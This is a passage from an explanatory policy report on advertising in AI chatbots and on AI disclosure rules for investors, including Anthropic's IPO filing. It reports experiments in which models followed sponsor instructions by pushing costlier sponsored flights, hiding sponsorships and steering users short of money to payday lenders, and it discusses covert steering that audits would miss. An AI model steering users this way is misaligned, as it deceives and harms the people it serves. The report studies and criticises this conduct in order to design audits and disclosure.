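|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
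| Raised a sponsored flight after the user had chosen another | 100% | 81–94% | 66–93% | 56–90% |
| Described the sponsored flight more favourably* | 93–97% | 18–51% | 3–34% | 0–4% |
| Did not disclose the sponsorship* | 35–38% | 81–99% | 65–74% | 95–100% |
| Left out the price* | 0% | 0–9% | 0% | 0% |
| Solved a maths problem but also promoted a study service | 47% | 0% | 39% | 25% |
| Suggested a sponsored payday lender to someone short of money | over 60% | 71% | over 60% | 0–1% |

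*Among answers that raised the sponsored flight.

Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The ranking of models depends heavily on the test. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the four to recommend the expensive flight, but when it brought up a sponsored flight, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. (How often it brought one up is uncertain, because the paper's text gives 28% and 50% but its table gives higher numbers.) The researchers found no false statements about the flights themselves, so checking answers for factual errors would have missed the bias.

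On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users with high-status jobs, such as surgeons and lawyers, and to 49% of users such as warehouse workers and single parents. When users could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the sponsored flight 21% of the time on average.

Wu and colleagues describe their prompts as suggestions that left the model free to decide. This is debatable, since one of them reads "Please prioritize displaying flights" from the sponsors, and companies generally want a model to follow such requests. The flight results therefore reflect both how readily a model follows its operator's instructions and how well it protects the user's interests. The payday-loan test separates the two better because its prompt asked the model to promote the lenders only when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Every model in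 that test except Claude 4.5 Opus still suggested them most of the time.

Instructions could also help the user. When the researchers told models to act only in the customer's interests, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. GPT-5.1 was an exception and often still recommended it more than 90% of the time. A company that wants honest recommendations therefore has to test its own model, because such an instruction may not be enough.

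The five models in the book experiment did not differ significantly in persuasiveness, while the models in the flight experiment differed greatly. These findings can both be true, because Salvi and colleagues ordered their models to persuade, whereas Wu and colleagues left theirs some room to refuse. The leading models may be about equally good at selling and differ mainly in how readily they do it. Newer models have since replaced them all, and the trend is hard to project because larger and newer Claude and Gemini models favoured users more, while those in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families favoured them less.

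In both experiments, the researchers told the models to promote products. The book experiment is good evidence that people will follow the recommendations of a model instructed this way, and the flight experiment is good evidence that many models will carry out such an instruction. Neither is evidence that any company gives its chatbot this instruction, and OpenAI says that advertising plays no part in ChatGPT's answers.

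### Ads beside an answer and influence inside it

The ads OpenAI describes sit beside an answer, while the experiments mostly studied influence inside one, and this difference affects how much users stand to lose. Suppose ChatGPT recommends the product worth 10 to a user, and an ad underneath offers a product worth 6. If one user in ten buys the advertised product instead, the average value users get falls from 10 to 9.6. If ChatGPT promotes the advertised product in the answer itself and persuades six users in ten to buy it, the average falls to 7.6. Users can also compare a separate ad with ChatGPT's advice, which they can't do when the advice itself is the ad.

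The book experiment does not show that OpenAI's labels fail, because Salvi and colleagues labelled products that the chatbot was actively promoting. A label may work much better when the answer above it is honest. Their chatbot with neutral descriptions is closer to ChatGPT, and it swayed few people. However, it placed unlabelled sponsored books first among its own recommendations. Neither study tested a labelled ad below an independent answer, which is the format that ChatGPT began with.

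Some formats would fall between the two. In January OpenAI suggested that users might soon be able to ask an ad questions before deciding whether to buy. The conversation could be clearly labelled and separate from the original answer, but a model would still be doing the selling. If the user asked how the product compared with a cheaper one, the model would face the same conflict as the flight-booking assistant. In August OpenAI announced a plan to let businesses reach users in "more native ways", which could also lead to such formats, though the company has not said what it means by that.

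Salvi and colleagues suggest that regulators might require companies to separate recommendations from commercial objectives. A company could do this by not telling the model that writes the answer which advertisers are bidding, so that the model could not favour them in that conversation. But the company could still have trained the model to favour certain products, and an auditor would find no instruction to do so in the prompt. Wu and colleagues tested only prompts, but they name training rewards as another way to direct a model towards sponsored products.

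## Which monetization figures companies should disclose

Companies that run chatbots already have much of the information that outside researchers try to infer from tests. They track metrics such as active users, time spent and ad load (the share of what users see that is advertising). The AI Disclosures Project wants companies to publish these figures early enough for outsiders to notice when a decline begins, because by the time it is obvious, the company may depend on the ad revenue.

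### From platforms to AI companies

The idea is older than the group's work on AI. In 2021 Strauss, O'Reilly, Mazzucato and Josh Ryan-Collins published *Crouching tiger, hidden dragons*, a policy report arguing that the rules for US annual reports (10-Ks) help Big Tech conceal its market power. A policy brief on digital disclosures followed in 2023. The gap in disclosure is easiest to see in services that are free to users. A platform's annual report shows how much it earned from advertisers, but readers usually can't tell whether the money came from better targeting or from filling more of the page with ads.

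The group proposed a "monetization narrative", a passage in the 10-K explaining how a company earns revenue from its users' data, attention and activity.

O'Reilly made a similar case for AI in June 2023, proposing that regulators start with the measurements developers already use. *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) compares this approach to the history of accounting. After the 1929 crash, accountants standardized methods that businesses had developed over centuries, and Congress then required companies that sold shares to the public to report in a standard format. The AI Disclosures Project hoped to write an equivalent for AI. By its own account, it made little progress at first because the technology was too new for a common language. It then realized that technology companies' internal dashboards already record much of what a regulator would need.

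### What companies tell investors about AI

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined what listed companies already report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to announce certain significant events on Form 8-K within four business days. The researchers collected 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Of the 7,440 filings with enough text to classify, a small language model rated the tone of 66.6% as positive, 18.4% as negative and 15.1% as neutral. Most filings concerned commercial matters such as partnerships and financial results, and safety rarely came up.

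Two-thirds of the filings are positive, which is weak evidence that companies avoid reporting bad news, since they may sign deals more often than their AI systems fail. A stronger test would take a list of harmful events and check how many the companies reported. The more useful finding is that Amazon made only 14 of the filings and Microsoft 10, so the filings reveal little about the companies with the most influence over AI. Strauss and colleagues conclude that a new annual requirement would do more to make those companies transparent.

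Their proposals rely on materiality, the test in securities law for what companies must disclose. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider it important when deciding whether to invest. A faulty model that misprices a bank's loans could easily be material, while a routine model update with no effect on the business would not be.

Strauss and colleagues model their proposal for AI disclosure on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which requires a company to report a material cyber incident on an 8-K within four business days and describe in its 10-K how it manages cyber risks. They want a dedicated 8-K item for AI incidents and a standing 10-K section on AI strategy, oversight and dependence on outside suppliers.

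Incident reports suit sudden failures, such as data breaches, better than slow decline. The working paper partly addresses this by suggesting that companies consider filing a report when a change to an AI system causes a statistically significant shift in engagement, clicks or purchases, or when they change the system's objectives. A new instruction to favour advertisers might prompt a company to consider a report, but a gradual increase in advertising might not, because each quarter would look much like the one before.

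In their essay of the same month, Strauss and O'Reilly reduce the programme to four fixes. The SEC should define which AI risks are material, add AI to the 8-K and 10-K, and bring cases against companies that mislead investors about AI. The fix they list first is to stop large AI companies from avoiding these requirements by staying private. A US company used to face public reporting once it had 500 shareholders of record. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the limit to 2,000, or 500 who are not wealthy "accredited" investors, and excluded employees paid in shares. A fund that pools many people's money counts as one shareholder. Strauss and O'Reilly would count the investors behind each fund, narrow the exemption for employees and cap private fundraising. The working paper suggests a cap of $1 billion over a company's lifetime or 250 shareholders.

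### The wishlist and Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic chose to enter the public reporting system. It published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, amended it on 2 November and listed on 19 November. Almost a year earlier, *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist* had set out what the filing should contain.

The list begins with information that existing rules largely cover: three years of audited accounts, the major shareholders, contracts with the cloud companies that are also Anthropic's investors and competitors, and the cost of copyright lawsuits over training data. It then goes beyond those rules with usage figures, including monthly active API users, enterprise customers, API calls, the split of use by model and country, and the number of applications built on Claude. It also includes safety and performance figures, such as refusals, attempts to get around the model's safeguards, harmful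 outputs, benchmark scores and uptime.

The last disclosure is a monetization narrative, in which Anthropic would explain what it optimizes its models for and which commercial incentives enter their training. It would also explain how it earns money from the businesses around Claude, including whether some partners get preferential treatment. This matters because Claude makes commercial choices when it picks a tool or a search result. Anthropic would also describe indirect gains, such as user data that improves later models.

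Several published analyses of Anthropic's IPO filing make a comparison possible. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, assess the amended filing. Van Ess (2026), in *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes*, searched the original filing and its earlier drafts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, covers the finances, and Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, covers the products.

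| Requested item | What the prospectus contains | Bears on monetization? |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Revenue: $4.6 billion for 2025, then $33.2 billion for January to September 2026 | Yes, in total only |
| Ownership and control | Share classes and voting rights | No |
| Computing commitments | About $800 billion, with amounts for each partner | Indirectly, through costs |
| Cloud companies' contracts | Described, but computing contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft not attached | Yes |
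| Revenue shared with cloud companies | Their combined share of sales (over 40%), but no figures for each company | Yes |
| Enterprise customers | 11,900 customers above $100,000 | Yes |
| Volume of use | No token volumes | Yes |
| Safety incidents and reliability | Selected incidents and a March 2026 outage | No |
| Benchmark scores | Some, including a test of hacking skills | No |

Checking the smaller items, such as monthly active users and refusal rates, would take a search of the whole 335-page document.

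Without token figures, people can mistake revenue from longer answers for growing demand. A token is a small piece of text, and Anthropic bills most of its usage-based sales by the token. If a model's average answer grew from 500 tokens to 700 without becoming more useful, customers who pay by use would spend 40% more. Strauss and O'Reilly want AI companies to report volumes, revenue per token and cost per token under common definitions, much as oil and gas producers report their output, average prices and production costs.

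The prospectus does contain one relevant product figure. Rijo quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. That is some evidence against padded answers, at least for this model, though it is a single comparison that the company chose to publish.

Van Ess reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue from January to September 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion with the third-quarter results included. This figure was not on the wishlist, but a monetization narrative should include this kind of information because it shows where a company's revenue conflicts with its own rules.

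Rijo reports that Anthropic describes Claude as built to follow written rules about safety and honesty. This describes intended behaviour, not whether commercial goals also enter the training. What the algorithms optimize for was the most critical disclosure on the wishlist, yet the two gaps that Strauss and O'Reilly single out in their November article concern Anthropic's cloud partners and its tokens. That may be a sensible choice, since they think existing SEC rules can largely close the first gap, but full disclosure on both would still not show whether a chatbot steers its users.

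The accounts also weaken one premise of the wishlist, which predicted "immense pressure" to monetize users because no leading model provider was profitable. Anthropic is close to breaking even without selling advertisements. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17.0 billion.

For the same reason, Anthropic is a poor test of whether companies will disclose advertising metrics. Rijo notes that Anthropic's original filing never mentions advertising. OpenAI's prospectus will be a much better test. Parekh writes that OpenAI had also filed by June 2026, but in late October it had yet to publish its accounts and analysts expected the listing in 2027. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, expects the finances of OpenAI's consumer business to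 look different from Anthropic's.

OpenAI's confidential drafts should become public along with its prospectus, as Anthropic's did. Van Ess compared Anthropic's versions and found that the 9 October draft warned that the FTC might demand information, while the public version, 17 days later, disclosed that it had. Comparing OpenAI's versions could show whether the company added or removed advertising figures while the SEC was reviewing its filing.

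### A two-quarter report for an ad-funded chatbot

A hypothetical chatbot illustrates what people could learn from such figures. It answers 1,000 shopping questions in each of two quarters, and the best organic recommendation always costs $100.

| Figure | First quarter | Second quarter | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad load (answers with a labelled ad) | 5% | 12% | The wishlist, which names ad load per user |
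| Price gap between the sponsored product and the best organic one | 2% | 9% | Added for this example, following the Amazon study |
| Answers steered without a labelled ad | 0% | 5% | Added for this example |

Ad load alone shows that users saw 2.4 times as many advertisements. That could be harmless if the advertised products were good value. The price gap shows that they became worse value, unless their quality rose too. The two figures can be combined by asking how much more users would pay if they bought every advertised product:

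- First quarter: 50 ads × $2 = $100
- Second quarter: 120 ads × $9 = $1,080

Most people will ignore most ads, so the real cost would be far lower. If one ad in 20 led to a purchase, the cost would have gone from $5 to $54. Either way, the cost to users has risen almost elevenfold, which neither figure would show by itself.

In the second quarter, the company also lets advertisers steer 50 of the 880 answers that carry no ad, and each of those answers recommends a product costing $9 more than the best one. This adds $450, for a total of $1,530. Ad load is still 12%, because it counts only labelled ads. If the company replaced some of its labelled ads with steering, ad load would fall and the report would seem to show an improvement.

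Steering can also distort the price gap. Suppose it raises the price of the supposedly organic recommendation from $100 to $105. If the advertised product still costs $109, the reported gap shrinks from 9% to just under 4%.

Measuring steering therefore requires a comparison that the advertising business can't influence. An auditor could ask the model the same questions with and without any information about advertisers, and count how often the recommendation changes. This would detect steering from the model's instructions. To rule out steering from training, the auditor would also need to know what the training rewarded.

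The other metrics that Strauss and his co-authors mention would help readers interpret the figures. If purchases per ad rose while the price gap widened, the advertised products might have improved, or the chatbot might have become better at selling poor ones. How often companies report also matters. President Trump has proposed that US companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. In that case, readers of this report would see a single average ad load of 8.5% and no sign that it was rising.

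### Objections to disclosure

Materiality concerns what matters to investors, and investors might be delighted by the second quarter in the example. The figures are still material, since a reasonable investor would want to know where the growth came from and whether it could last. Once the figures are public, users' advocates can read them too. But securities law will miss harm that is serious for some users and too small to affect the company's value. Anthropic's disclosure of the FTC's demand, which concerned its consumer protection and data practices, shows how a possible harm to consumers can become material to investors, though by then a regulator had already started asking questions. The objection therefore seems largely right, and disclosure to investors can only be part of the answer. According to the wishlist, there is more scope in the European Union, where lawmakers could combine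 the disclosure duties in the Digital Services Act with accounting and listing rules.

Companies can also game metrics. For example, a chatbot provider could lower its reported ad load by counting one long answer as several short ones. Common definitions would make this harder. The wishlist's other safeguard comes from segment reporting, in which companies report on each business line using the measures their managers rely on. A company has less reason to distort a number it needs for its own decisions, although it could still manage by one metric and publish another. An auditor with access to the internal dashboards could check whether it does.

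O'Reilly accepts that some operating metrics will be trade secrets, and leaves open which ones companies should publish and which they should show only to auditors. Secrecy is a weak reason to withhold ad load, because a rival can estimate it by asking the chatbot enough questions. Training objectives are a harder case. According to the wishlist, Europe might require only non-proprietary information that companies already track, but a company could then call its training objectives proprietary and withhold the information most relevant to steering. Companies can black out parts of the contracts they attach to securities filings, as Anthropic did. As a similar compromise, an auditor could inspect the training objectives in private and publish only whether advertising revenue plays any part in them.

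In the United States, the constitutional protection of free speech limits what the government can force companies to disclose. Perault explains in *AI Model Facts*, an article for Andreessen Horowitz, that courts generally allow compelled commercial disclosures if they are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. A federal appeals court found that two California laws failed such tests. One made companies assess the risks their services posed to children, and the other made social media companies report on their content moderation policies.

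Ad load should be fairly safe under this standard because it is a count. But a price gap requires someone to decide which product is best, and a monetization narrative could require a company to give opinions about its own risks. The comparison with the California laws is imperfect, because those laws did not concern reports to investors, in which companies already discuss their risks. Counts like ad load would survive a legal challenge most easily, but they don't capture steering.

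Perault also argues that disclosure rules burden startups more than large companies. Most of the SEC proposals would apply to listed companies, but a threshold of 250 shareholders could affect some fairly small private ones. Perault's alternative is a short fact sheet for each model, with details such as its release date, supported languages and benchmark scores. None of the suggested details covers how the company makes money from its users.

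Publishing figures may change nothing if nobody acts on them. Strauss and colleagues believe the cybersecurity rule has worked, partly because of strong enforcement. Most users will never read a 10-K, and even "Sponsored" labels beside the products had little effect in the book experiment, so disclosure has to work through investors, journalists, rivals and regulators.

Investors may be the least reliable of these. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and an independent trust selects four of the seven directors. Strauss and O'Reilly argue that this structure makes disclosure more important. The structure also limits what disclosure can achieve, because shareholders who dislike a figure can sell their shares but can't outvote the founders. If steering is profitable, many shareholders may not object to it. Regulators have more reason to act on behalf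 of users. With the figures from the example, the FTC could ask questions after the second quarter, without waiting for complaints from users who may never notice that they paid too much.
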